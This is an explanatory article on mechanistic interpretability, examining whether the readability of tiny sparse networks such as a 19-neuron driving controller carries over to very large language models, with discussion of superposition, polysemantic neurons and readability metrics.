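# Whether the interpretability of tiny sparse neural networks survives scaling

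## What makes a network readable, and what does sparse mean?

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training, not from rules a programmer wrote, so its developers often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, tries to recover the computation from those numbers, much as an engineer might work out a program's logic from its machine code.

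People seem to have managed to read a few very small networks this way, and the best known of them steers a car. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that uses 19 neurons and 253 connections to turn 32 inputs into steering commands. In *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), a press release from IST Austria, one of the institutes involved, Ramin Hasani said that the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. People still disagree about whether anyone can read a much larger network in the same way, and much of the dispute comes from people meaning different things by "read" and "sparse".

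Readable sparse networks are far smaller than the largest language models. The driving controller has only 19 neurons, but a separate image-processing network first reduces the camera picture to 32 inputs, and the two together have 75,000 trainable parameters. Among language models built to have few connections, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of connections and keep the models readable. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and which the company described as the largest open-weight model in the world, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 92 layers with 896 sub-networks each, and 3,072 neurons in every sub-network. That makes about 250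 million neurons, or some 13 million for each one in the driving controller.

### The parts of a network

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. One common choice turns every negative sum into zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, *a*, is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activation changes with every input. The neurons in the driving controller follow a different equation, but they also use weights to combine inputs.

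Neurons sit in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer takes the activations of the layer before it as its inputs. Modern language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer, which is a stack of blocks that processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each block has an attention part, which carries information from one token to another, and an MLP layer, which contains the neurons and works on each token separately. Each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each entry in the list is a residual channel. Every attention part and MLP layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back to it. A neuron in an early block can therefore influence a neuron many blocks later without any neuron in between, which makes the wiring harder to follow than in the simplest networks.

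A language model learns by predicting the next token. It assigns a probability to every candidate, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and about 0.69 if it was 0.5.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether the current word is inside a quotation. One neuron may represent a feature alone, or many may represent it jointly through a pattern of activations. A circuit is the set of neurons and connections that carries out one behaviour. *Zoom In* (2020), an article in the journal Distill, introduced circuits as a research programme on the premise that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights.

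A plausible circuit can be wrong, so researchers usually check it by ablation, which means switching off parts of the network to see what it can no longer do. Gao and colleagues switch off a part by freezing it at its average activation over the training text. A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is frozen, and necessary if the behaviour collapses when only the circuit is frozen. Their usual standard for sufficiency was a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. They concede that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

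### Three things called sparse

An ordinary, dense network can be drawn as two rows of four lamps, with a wire from every lamp in the top row to every lamp in the bottom row, for a total of 16 wires.

Permanently removing twelve of the wires makes the network weight-sparse, which means that most of its connections are exactly zero, whatever the input. Each lamp in the bottom row then has about one wire left, so a person has very little to trace to find out what lights it.

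Now suppose the twelve wires are put back, but only one lamp in each row lights up for any given input. This network is activation-sparse. Different inputs light different lamps, so understanding the whole network still requires understanding all 16 wires.

A mixture of experts replaces a dense layer with a few hundred copies of it, called experts, each with its own learned weights, and a router that sends each token to a handful of them. Most experts are inactive for any given token, but every neuron in an active expert still has all its connections.

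The published models differ widely in which of these they have, and how much. The sparsest models of Gao and colleagues keep about 1 weight in 1,000. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes each neuron as having a few dozen connections, instead of the thousands in a dense network. These models also have mild activation sparsity, with 1 activation in 4 nonzero. The driving controller also has sparse connections, but far less so. If all 32 inputs and all 19 neurons could feed every neuron, it would have 969 connections. It has 253, about a quarter of that.

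Kimi K3 is sparse only in how it selects experts. The technical paper *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the router activates 16 of 896 experts per token, so 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters take part, a little under 4%. This saves computation, but it differs from the kind of sparsity that made the small networks readable. Gao and colleagues class mixtures of experts as "weight-dense" because almost none of their weights are zero. Expert routing might separately help readability, and Gao and colleagues are hopeful about combining it with weight sparsity, but a result about small circuits in a weight-sparse model is no evidence about a model like Kimi K3.

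### Neurons with more than one job

A monosemantic neuron responds to one thing, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. An observer cannot tell from the neuron's activation alone which of the four is present.

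A neuron that seems polysemantic may be responding to a shared property that nobody has thought of. The explainer *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a way to check this for a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats and cars. If the neuron responds to sleekness, other sleek things such as snakes and ferrets should activate it too. In language, a neuron can also look polysemantic because two meanings share one word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) points out that a neuron active for both "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside may simply be responding to the word. A count of polysemantic neurons therefore depends partly on how thoroughly researchers looked for a single description that fits each neuron.

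Lawrence Chan's *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (2024) distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A neuron can be polysemantic for other reasons, so polysemanticity alone doesn't show that a network uses superposition.

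Whatever the cause, polysemantic neurons make poor building blocks for circuits. Marks, Rager and colleagues argue in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that circuits made of neurons or whole attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) are unsuitable for many practical uses because neurons and heads are so hard to interpret.

This is why many researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the model under study as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It approximates a layer's activations **x** as **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …, where each **d** is a fixed pattern across the neurons, each f is the strength of that pattern for the current input, and **b** is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce **x** closely while keeping the total of the f's small, so that most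 of them are zero. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, and mostly analyzed one autoencoder that rewrote those neurons as 4,096 features. They found the features considerably easier to interpret than the neurons. The method produces activation sparsity in the autoencoder, while the model under study keeps all its connections.

Before settling on autoencoders, the same team tried to train language models whose neurons would be readable from the start. They still got polysemantic neurons even when only one neuron could be active at a time, and concluded that no change of architecture would produce a fully monosemantic language model. The experiments they describe limited how many neurons could be active, and Gao and colleagues later got much cleaner neurons by limiting connections instead. This does not contradict the earlier conclusion,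 because Gao and colleagues do not report a fully monosemantic model either. In their circuits for harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several neurons that also have other functions.

### Labels, circuits and whole networks

A network, or part of one, is readable if a person can say what it does and check whether that is correct. People who say they have read a network may have done any of three different things.

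One way to read a network is to label its neurons correctly. A label such as "quote detector", which Gao and colleagues gave to one of their neurons, is a claim about what activates the neuron. It should hold over varied text, including text written to break it. The tests that Bricken and colleagues set for features also apply to neurons, and they require the neuron's effect on later layers to fit the label as well. A label that holds on a narrow task can fail outside it. When Gao and colleagues checked the parts of their quotation circuit against all of the training text, some had a single meaning and others did not.

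Researchers can verify a circuit for one behaviour by using ablations to show that it is necessary and sufficient. A good circuit can also help them predict what the model will do. Gao and colleagues studied how one of their models counted brackets and correctly predicted that very long lists would make it choose the wrong closing bracket. But that prediction was only about brackets, and even a clean circuit explains only some of what its own parts do. For example, the four main components of the circuit that closes quotations have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them.

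Or they may have an account of the whole network that predicts its behaviour on inputs nobody has tried, including inputs that trigger several behaviours at once. Bricken and colleagues describe reasoning about the entire network as the field's hope. OpenAI does not claim to have such an account even for the small weight-sparse models, and acknowledges that large parts of their computation "remain uninterpreted".

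An invented smoke alarm network shows how much these can differ. It has two neurons and two inputs, smoke and steam, each 1 when present and 0 when absent. Neuron A copies the smoke input and neuron B copies the steam input. The alarm sounds when A − B is greater than 0.5. Its makers trained it on equal numbers of rooms with only smoke, only steam or neither, and it gets all of them right.

The labels "smoke detector" for A and "steam detector" for B are correct for every input. The circuit that runs from smoke through A to the alarm also passes its ablations. When B is frozen at its average over the training rooms, one third, a room with smoke gives 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 and the alarm sounds, while a room without smoke gives −0.33 and the alarm stays silent, so the circuit is sufficient. When A is frozen at its average, also one third, the result never rises above 0.33 and the alarm never sounds,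 so A is necessary.

Then a kitchen catches fire while a pot is boiling. A − B is 1 − 1 = 0, so the alarm stays silent. Someone who knew only the two labels and the verified circuit would have expected it to sound. Training could not have exposed the fault because no training room had both smoke and steam. An alarm that ignored B would have done equally well in training and would have sounded in the kitchen. It would have the same neurons and labels as the first alarm, with only one weight changed.

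Anyone who looks at this alarm's wiring sees the minus sign at once. With two neurons, getting from labels to a full account takes almost no work. It may also be feasible with 19. If each neuron could only be on or off, there would be 524,288 combinations, which a computer could run through in moments. With 250 million neurons, nobody can list the combinations. Bricken and colleagues make the same point about far smaller models. The space of possible internal states grows exponentially with size, and they see no way to understand it unless it splits into parts that people can understand one at a time. Correct labels for the parts of a large model are therefore evidence about the whole only so far as those parts work independently, unlike smoke and steam in the alarm.

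## What was shown about the 19-neuron driving controller?

With only 19 neurons, the driving controller should be a good candidate for a complete explanation. AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) quotes Ramin Hasani as saying that his team could identify the role of every cell, and that this degree of interpretability is impossible for larger deep learning models. The evidence for the first claim is weaker than his wording suggests. The most direct evidence is a set of plots of what each neuron did while the car drove around one track. These plots support labels for individual neurons, but they do not show how the neurons work together to produce a steering command.

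### A wiring plan borrowed from a worm

The controller is a neural circuit policy (NCP), a small network whose layout imitates the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues had earlier adapted a model of an actual circuit from the worm for control tasks in simulation and in the real world (*Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, 2018). NCPs keep the order of the stages in the worm's nervous system but not its individual connections. The details come from Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), which contains an earlier version of the driving paper.

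Signals pass through four stages. The 32 sensory neurons, which are not counted among the 19, hold the inputs from the image network. They feed 12 interneurons, which feed 6 command neurons, which feed 1 motor neuron, whose activation gives the steering command. The command neurons also feed one another, so signals can circulate among them.

A program chooses the individual connections at random within this plan. It connects each sensory neuron and interneuron to a fixed number of neurons in the next stage, and randomly makes each connection excitatory or inhibitory. If a neuron ends up with no input, the program gives it roughly as many inputs as its neighbours have. It then adds random connections among the command neurons and links some of those neurons to the motor neuron.

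This plan fixes the order in which signals travel, but training determines what each neuron does. A second controller built to the same plan would have different connections, so researchers would have to interpret it from scratch.

The neurons are also modelled on biology. In slightly simplified notation, this is the equation that Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, give for one neuron:

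C · dx/dt = g(e − x) + w₁S(a₁y₁ + b₁)(e₁ − x) + w₂S(a₂y₂ + b₂)(e₂ − x) + …

The neuron's activation is x, and dx/dt is its rate of change. A larger capacitance C makes x change more slowly. The leak term g(e − x) pulls x back towards a resting value e with strength g.

Each incoming connection then adds a term, where y is the sending neuron's activation. The function S turns any number into one between 0 and 1. How sharply S rises with y depends on a, and b sets the level of y at which this rise happens. The connection's strength when S is 1 is w, and e is the value towards which the connection pulls x.

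Suppose C and g are both 1, the resting value is 0, and a single connection pulls x towards 1. If the connection's present strength (w times the opening of the valve) is 1, x settles at 0.5. If the strength is 3, x settles at 0.75 and approaches that value twice as fast. A stronger input therefore changes both where the neuron settles and how quickly it reacts. A time constant is a measure of reaction speed, and because this one varies with the input, the team named these liquid time-constant neurons.

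Such a neuron can do more than an ordinary one, but it is harder to interpret. Each connection has four numbers (w, a, b and e) instead of a single weight, and these account for most of the controller's 1,065 parameters. The neuron's activation also depends on its own value a moment earlier. The software updates the activation six times per camera frame, at 30 frames per second.

### Learning to steer by imitation

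The team trained the network to imitate human drivers. People drove a Toyota Prius with a forward-facing camera while instruments recorded the curvature of their path. The network predicted this curvature for each frame, and a simple formula converted the prediction into a steering wheel angle. Training reduced the squared error of the predictions, with extra weight on bends because the recordings contained relatively few of them.

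Each camera picture has 200 by 78 pixels in three colours, or 46,800 numbers. A convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the picture to detect patterns, turns these into the controller's 32 inputs. The team trained the convolutional network and the controller together on clips of 16 frames, about half a second of driving.

Hasani compares the result with three larger networks. Two of them, an LSTM and a CT-RNN, are recurrent, meaning that they carry information forward from earlier frames. The LSTM is a standard design with gates that control what information it keeps, and the CT-RNN has simpler continuous-time neurons. Both use the same design of image network as the NCP. The third network is purely convolutional and steers from the current frame alone. To measure the networks' errors, the team recorded about five hours of driving around Boston and split the recordings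 into ten parts. They trained each network on nine parts and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until every part had served as the test.

| Network | Controller neurons | Controller connections | Controller parameters | Image-network parameters | Test error (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 19 | 253 | 1,065 | 79,420 | 3.22 ± 3.92 |
| CT-RNN | 64 | 6,112 | 6,273 | 79,420 | 3.43 ± 4.55 |
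| LSTM | 64 | 24,640 | 24,897 | 79,420 | 3.17 ± 3.85 |
| Convolutional only | – | – | – | 5,068,900 | 4.28 ± 4.63 |

The LSTM controller has 97 times as many connections as the NCP. But when the image network is included, the NCP system has only 23% fewer parameters than the LSTM system. The NCP system is about 63 times smaller than the purely convolutional network.

The NCP and the LSTM had practically the same error, given how much their errors varied from one part of the recordings to another. But the NCP left the road less often than the other networks as the team added more random noise to the camera images. In these tests, the networks steered the car on a private track at a constant 4.47 metres per second (about 16 km/h). The strongest noise typically shifted a pixel by about 0.55, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. At two places that Hasani shows in detail, the LSTM and the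 convolutional network steered off the road under the strongest noise, while the NCP and the CT-RNN stayed on it. These comparisons rest on only a few laps at each noise level.

The staged wiring seemed to matter for accuracy too. When the team kept the 19 neurons but connected all of them to each other, the test error rose from 3.22 to 5.18, and random wiring without the stages did just as badly. Farsang and colleagues later found a much smaller difference in a driving simulator built from real recordings, where they tested networks on 125 summer drives and 125 winter drives. With liquid time-constant neurons, neither the staged nor the fully connected version crashed. The wiring mattered more with the simpler CT-RNN neurons. A fully connected CT-RNN network left the road in winter even without added noise, but the staged versions did not.

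### The evidence that every cell has a role

Hasani defines "interpretability" broadly, by whether a system meets goals such as causality, fairness, robustness, reliability, usability and trust, so steering well through noise counts as evidence of it. But good steering doesn't show that anyone can understand the network, because a network that nobody understands could steer equally well.

Other evidence comes from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network. The team made them with VisualBackProp, which averages the outputs of the last convolutional layer into one coarse picture, enlarges that picture to the size of the layer before, multiplies the two, and repeats this back to the first layer. The NCP's maps mostly highlighted the area around the road's horizon. The LSTM's maps highlighted the roadsides and changed with the lighting, and the purely convolutional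 network's maps highlighted the roadsides and ignored the road itself. The NCP's maps also changed least when the team added noise.

But the maps are calculated only from the outputs of the convolutional layers, not from the controller's 253 connections, so they cannot show what any of the 19 neurons does. The controller affects the maps only indirectly, because it was trained together with those layers. A map also shows where something in the picture mattered, but not what the network detected there. It does not trace a circuit or explain the whole network.

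The team also applied principal component analysis, a method that finds shared patterns in many changing quantities, to the activity of all the neurons together. A single pattern accounted for 92% of the variation in the NCP's neurons during driving, compared with 51% for the LSTM, 60% for the CT-RNN and 83% for the convolutional network. This pattern took different values on bends and on straight road, and a second one mostly followed fine corrections. The first pattern is a useful summary of the whole network's activity, but it does not explain how the network produces that activity. It also casts some doubt on the idea that every cell has its own role, because either most of the neurons rise and fall together or a few with large swings account for most of the variation.

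The plots of single neurons bear most directly on Hasani's claim. Each one is a map of the track, coloured by the activation of one neuron at each point. A matching map shows the neuron's reaction speed. Hasani describes five neurons in words:

- The motor neuron's activation follows the main manoeuvres, and its reactions slow down in turns.
- One interneuron becomes active in left turns and reacts faster there.
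- Another interneuron becomes active in right turns.
- One command neuron is active on straight road and switches off in left turns.
- Another command neuron handles small corrections on straight road.

He includes plots for the other 14 neurons and writes that the same kind of interpretation extends to every cell.

These labels are plausible, but the plots all come from laps of one track, always driven counterclockwise, so every left turn came at one of the same few places. A neuron that responds to left turns would produce the same plot as one that responds to something else at those places, such as a gap in the trees.

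Switching neurons off would be a better test. If the left-turn interneuron does what its label implies, the car should do badly on left bends without it and drive normally elsewhere. The thesis reports no such experiment on the driving controller, although it uses ablation in a separate chapter about LSTMs. A complete set would have been small, with only 19 single neurons and 171 pairs to switch off. Testing the pairs would help to catch interactions like the one that silenced the smoke alarm.

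The evidence also does not trace a circuit. One command neuron switches off in left turns, just when one interneuron switches on, so the interneuron may inhibit it. The trained connections could confirm this or rule it out, but Hasani's account describes only the activity of each neuron and does not follow any signal from the inputs to the steering command. It also makes no predictions about roads the network has not seen, which an understanding of the whole controller would allow. The controller may well be simple enough for someone to do all of this, but its small size does not show that anyone has.

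### What lies in front of the 19 neurons

Even a perfect account of the 19-neuron controller would leave most of the system unexplained. By the counts in Hasani's thesis, the image network has 79,420 of the system's 80,485 parameters (98.7%), and the controller has the rest.

The image network influences the steering, although it does not issue the steering command. According to *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, a press release from MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory involved, the network determines which parts of the picture matter and was trained together with the controller. Steering errors therefore shaped its filters, and the controller can respond only to what those filters pass on. Alexander Amini, another member of the team, played down the network's importance in the same press release, saying that it only extracts structural features from the pixels and "has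 nothing to do with the actual steering of the vehicle".

The image network has five layers with 180 filters in total. Hasani's thesis does not label any of the filters or any of the 32 inputs they produce for the controller. An explanation of a steering decision can therefore go back only as far as these inputs, as in "the interneuron was active because input 14 was high". We would have to interpret the image network, which is the other 98.7% of the model, to learn whether input 14 represents the edge of the road, a change in brightness or a mixture of the two.

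This also matters for the labels. The test track ran through a forest, and the team added artificial shadows to the training images because it was worried about the shadows of trees. If one of the inputs still responded partly to shadows, a neuron could appear to detect left turns on this track but fail to do so on an open road. The fault would be in the input, so studying only the 19 neurons would not reveal it.

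The task was also very narrow. The network kept a car in its lane, at a constant speed on the test track, and the team removed lane changes, crossings and congestion from the Boston recordings. They trained separate networks for the track because those trained on public roads did not handle its narrower, unmarked lanes well. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* presents the controller as suitable for task-specific parts of a self-driving system. A network that outputs one number and responds mainly to how the road bends may have readable neurons because it has few different things to represent. This controller alone cannot show whether its neurons are readable for that reason or because the network is small or sparsely wired.

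### Attempts to measure readability

Later work replaced descriptions of a few neurons with scores for the whole controller. For one score, Farsang and colleagues take the absolute value of the correlation between each neuron's activity and the road's curvature, then average it over all neurons. The score is 0 if no neuron's activity correlates with the curvature and 1 if every neuron's activity correlates with it perfectly.

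Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, summarise the earlier work as showing that sparsity makes these networks more interpretable. But in their own experiments, they gave several kinds of neuron the same lane-keeping task in networks where all 19 neurons were connected to each other. Average correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8, depending on the kind of neuron and the season. They conclude that the right kind of neuron can make even a fully connected network interpretable.

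If this score measures readability, a 19-neuron network doesn't need sparse wiring to be readable. But the 2026 version of the score compares each neuron with the network's own steering output, so a network whose 19 neurons all copied that output would score perfectly. The command neuron that handles small corrections on straight road would probably score badly, even though its job is easy to state. The score measures only how closely the neurons follow the road, and a readable neuron might have a different job.

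In 2023, Wang, Xiao and colleagues, including Hasani, presented a more demanding test in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. They argue that having few neurons is not enough to make a network readable, because a behaviour may be spread over many of them. They propose that each neuron in a readable controller should correspond to one strategy for part of the task.

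Wang and colleagues extract a network's strategies from its behaviour, because nobody knows in advance which ones it has learned. They let the network drive in a simulator and record each neuron's activity, along with the car's distance from the centre of the lane and the error in its heading. For each neuron, they then fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that predicts the neuron's activity from those measurements. The first question might be whether the car is less than 0.2 metres to one side of the centre, and the next whether its heading is off by less than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). Each route through the tree describes one situation, such as "right of centre and pointing left", which they treat as a strategy.

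Their most informative score is the mutual information gap. For each strategy, they measure how much information each neuron's activity carries about whether the network is using that strategy, then subtract the second-highest value from the highest. They also correct for strategies that overlap. The gap is 1 if one neuron carries all the information about a strategy and the others carry none, and 0 if the top two neurons carry equal amounts.

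Wang and colleagues compared six kinds of small network. In the table, GRU is another gated recurrent design, ODE-RNN is a recurrent network based on differential equations, and CfC is a faster successor to the liquid time-constant network. "Routes per neuron" is the average number of situations that a neuron's tree distinguishes, and fewer routes make the explanation shorter. "Conditions correct" is the share of conditions about the car that the team inferred correctly from the neurons' activity alone. "Distance driven" is the fraction of the route that the car completed without crashing.

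| Network | Mutual information gap | Routes per neuron | Conditions correct | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.39 | 4.12 | 60% | 1.00 |
| LSTM | 0.20 | 4.25 | 52% | 1.00 |
| GRU | 0.16 | 3.88 | 62% | 0.92 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.16 | 5.25 | 55% | 0.42 |
| CfC | 0.14 | 5.50 | 55% | 0.99 |
| Fully connected | 0.14 | 4.88 | 54% | 1.00 |

The NCP has by far the largest gap, and it also came first on the two other tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a simulated two-legged robot run. This is the best evidence that something about NCPs makes their neurons easier to tell apart. For example, one command neuron in the running robot was most active when the robot was about to trip or flip over, so an engineer could monitor it as a warning sign.

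The same figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the role of every cell is known. A gap of 0.39 is well below 1, so information about a typical strategy is still shared among neurons. When Wang and colleagues inferred the car's situation from the neurons' activity, only 60% of the inferred conditions were true. They also examined only the 8 command neurons of a 30-neuron driving controller.

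The method has two limits, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Each tree uses data from a single moment, although the neurons have memory, and it can use only measurements that a person chose beforehand. If a neuron responded to shadows, a tree given only the car's position and heading would still describe it in terms of position and heading. The study also had no human participants. To connect their scores with human understanding, the team relied on an earlier experiment in which people took longer to process longer explanations and found them less satisfying.

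All of this work concerns labels, one of the kinds of reading distinguished earlier. The trees give each neuron a more precise label than a coloured map can, and the scores measure how distinct the labels are. Neither the trees nor the scores show how one neuron affects the next.

The results for CfC are the most relevant to scaling. Liquid time-constant networks are slow because a computer has to solve their equations in many small steps. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks*, identify this as a major obstacle to making such networks larger and propose the CfC, which calculates a neuron's activity directly from a formula. In the driving comparison, the CfC controller drove almost as well as the NCP, but its mutual information gap was about a third as large and its neurons needed the longest explanations of the six controllers compared. It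 also lacked the NCP's staged wiring, so the formula may not be the cause of these differences. Still, the formula made these networks easier to enlarge but did not by itself preserve the interpretability that the NCP was known for.

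## Why would one neuron respond to several unrelated things?

Language models have far more to represent than the driving controller does, and many of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The most influential explanation is superposition, in which features overlap because the network has more features than neurons. If so, a tiny network is readable because it has enough neurons for the few things it needs to represent, and it could become unreadable if it had more to learn.

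### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks simple enough to show superposition directly. They generated artificial inputs in which every number is a feature, so they knew exactly what there was to represent. Each input **x** is a list of n numbers. Each number is usually 0, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into a shorter list of m numbers, called hidden dimensions, and then rebuild the original:

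**x′** = ReLU(WᵀW**x** + **b**)

Each column of the table of weights W is one feature's direction in the hidden dimensions. Multiplying by W writes the features into the hidden dimensions, and multiplying by Wᵀ reads them out along the same directions. Each entry of WᵀW is therefore the overlap between two features. If two features overlap, activating one makes the other seem slightly active too, an error called interference. A negative bias b can remove small amounts of interference by making them negative numbers, which ReLU then turns into zero.

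Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature and added up over all inputs:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used a network with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, where each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network gave each of the 5 most important ones its own dimension and ignored the other 15. As they made the features rarer, the network began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. A network without the ReLU never did this, however rare the features were.

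The smallest example has two equally important features and one hidden dimension. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and when active, its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

The network could store the first feature and always output the mean of the second, p/2. It then makes no error on the first feature, and its expected squared error on the second is p/3 − p²/4.

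The network could instead store both features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. The hidden number is then x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, with value 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is active, with value 0.3, the outputs are 0 and 0.3, which is also correct. But if both are active with those values, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3. Whenever both features are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of that value is 1/6 on average, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected total squared error is p²/3.

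| Probability that a feature is active | Cost of storing one feature | Cost of storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing a neuron produces less error than ignoring a feature whenever p is below 4/7. As features become rarer, the error from ignoring one falls roughly in proportion to p, while the error from sharing falls with p², because sharing causes errors only when both features are active at once. This calculation compares only two fixed solutions. A trained network can also adjust its bias and the size of its weights, so it may start sharing at a different value of p.

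Elhage and colleagues trained networks on the same problem, varying how rare the features were and how important the second one was. The networks switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, making it share a dimension and giving it its own dimension. This gave the team some hope because it suggests that every model may have a regime with no superposition, though a model may perform much worse there.

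*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) explains the sharing of dimensions between features in terms of limited capacity. It treats each feature as receiving some fraction of a dimension, and finds that features share only when giving slightly more capacity to any of them would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature that is much more important than the rest gets a whole dimension.

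The hidden dimensions in this toy model have no activation function, so they resemble entries of the residual stream rather than neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained a second kind of network to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs with 40 neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 inputs. Each neuron handled a single feature when inputs were often active, but when inputs were rarely active, the network represented more features than it had neurons, and many neurons became polysemantic. Some of these responded strongly to one main feature and weakly to others, so they would look monosemantic if you checked only their strongest activations.

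### What this predicts for larger networks

The toy model implies that a network's readability depends on the ratio of useful features to neurons and on how rare the features are, not on size alone. A small network with one task may therefore avoid superposition even when a much larger network with many tasks cannot.

The driving controller fits this prediction, because it has only one task and some of its features, such as bends in the road, are common. Language has much rarer features. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, who probably come up less than once in a million tokens. By the formulas above, if two features were each active once in a million tokens, sharing a dimension would add about a million times less loss than ignoring one of them.

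Making a network wider doesn't necessarily make it easier to read. When the toy network had many more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features it learned, so the features were as crowded as before. Width would improve readability only once the network started to run out of useful features to add. But Elhage and colleagues expect mixtures of experts to have less superposition, because such models can have more neurons for the same amount of computation.

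These predictions come from networks trained on artificial data, and the team says it is very unclear which results apply to real networks. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for signs of superposition in actual language models. They wanted to explain scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its loss.

They first trained a version of the toy model with up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others, and controlled the amount of superposition with a training setting called weight decay. With weak superposition, the network represented only the most frequent features, and its loss depended on how often the features it left out occurred. With strong superposition, it represented all the features, and its loss came mainly from their overlaps.

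Geometry limits how small those overlaps can be. When many directions share m dimensions, a typical overlap is about 1/√m, or about 0.03 when m is 1,000. Since the loss depends on the square of the overlap, it should be proportional to 1/m. In the toy model, this held for a wide range of feature frequencies.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlaps between tokens in the final table of weights, which turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. The squared overlaps were roughly proportional to 1/width. The part of the loss that depends on model size was proportional to the width raised to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of −1, so doubling the width removes nearly half of this part of the loss.

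If this explanation is correct, overlapping features account for some of large models' performance, and developers have a reason to keep the overlap. Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. But they measured how the residual stream represents tokens, which provides little evidence about whether MLP neurons are polysemantic. The agreement in the exponent is also indirect evidence. They did not solve the toy model exactly, and they only sketch an argument for why the processing inside the layers should follow a similar law. They expect depth to matter more than width in models above 70 billion parameters.

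### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several things even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, calls this incidental polysemanticity and describes work on it by Lecomte and colleagues. Training starts from random weights, so two features may happen to begin with their strongest connection to the same neuron. In the networks Lecomte and colleagues studied, noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activations then kept such features together.

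Unrelated features can end up sharing a neuron by chance. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 100 neurons, about 26 neurons would receive two or more features and about 37 would receive none. With 1,000 neurons, about 5 would still receive two or more. Actual training is more complicated, but *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a review, reports that Lecomte and colleagues proved mathematically that features can share a neuron even when neurons outnumber features. Adding neurons would make this accidental sharing less common but would not rule it out.

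A neuron may also do a single job that looks like several. For example, a network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Some of the network's neurons would then respond to the sum of x and y, and others to the difference. If a researcher varied x and y separately, each neuron would seem to respond to two unrelated quantities. This would happen even though the network has only two quantities to represent and enough neurons to represent them separately.

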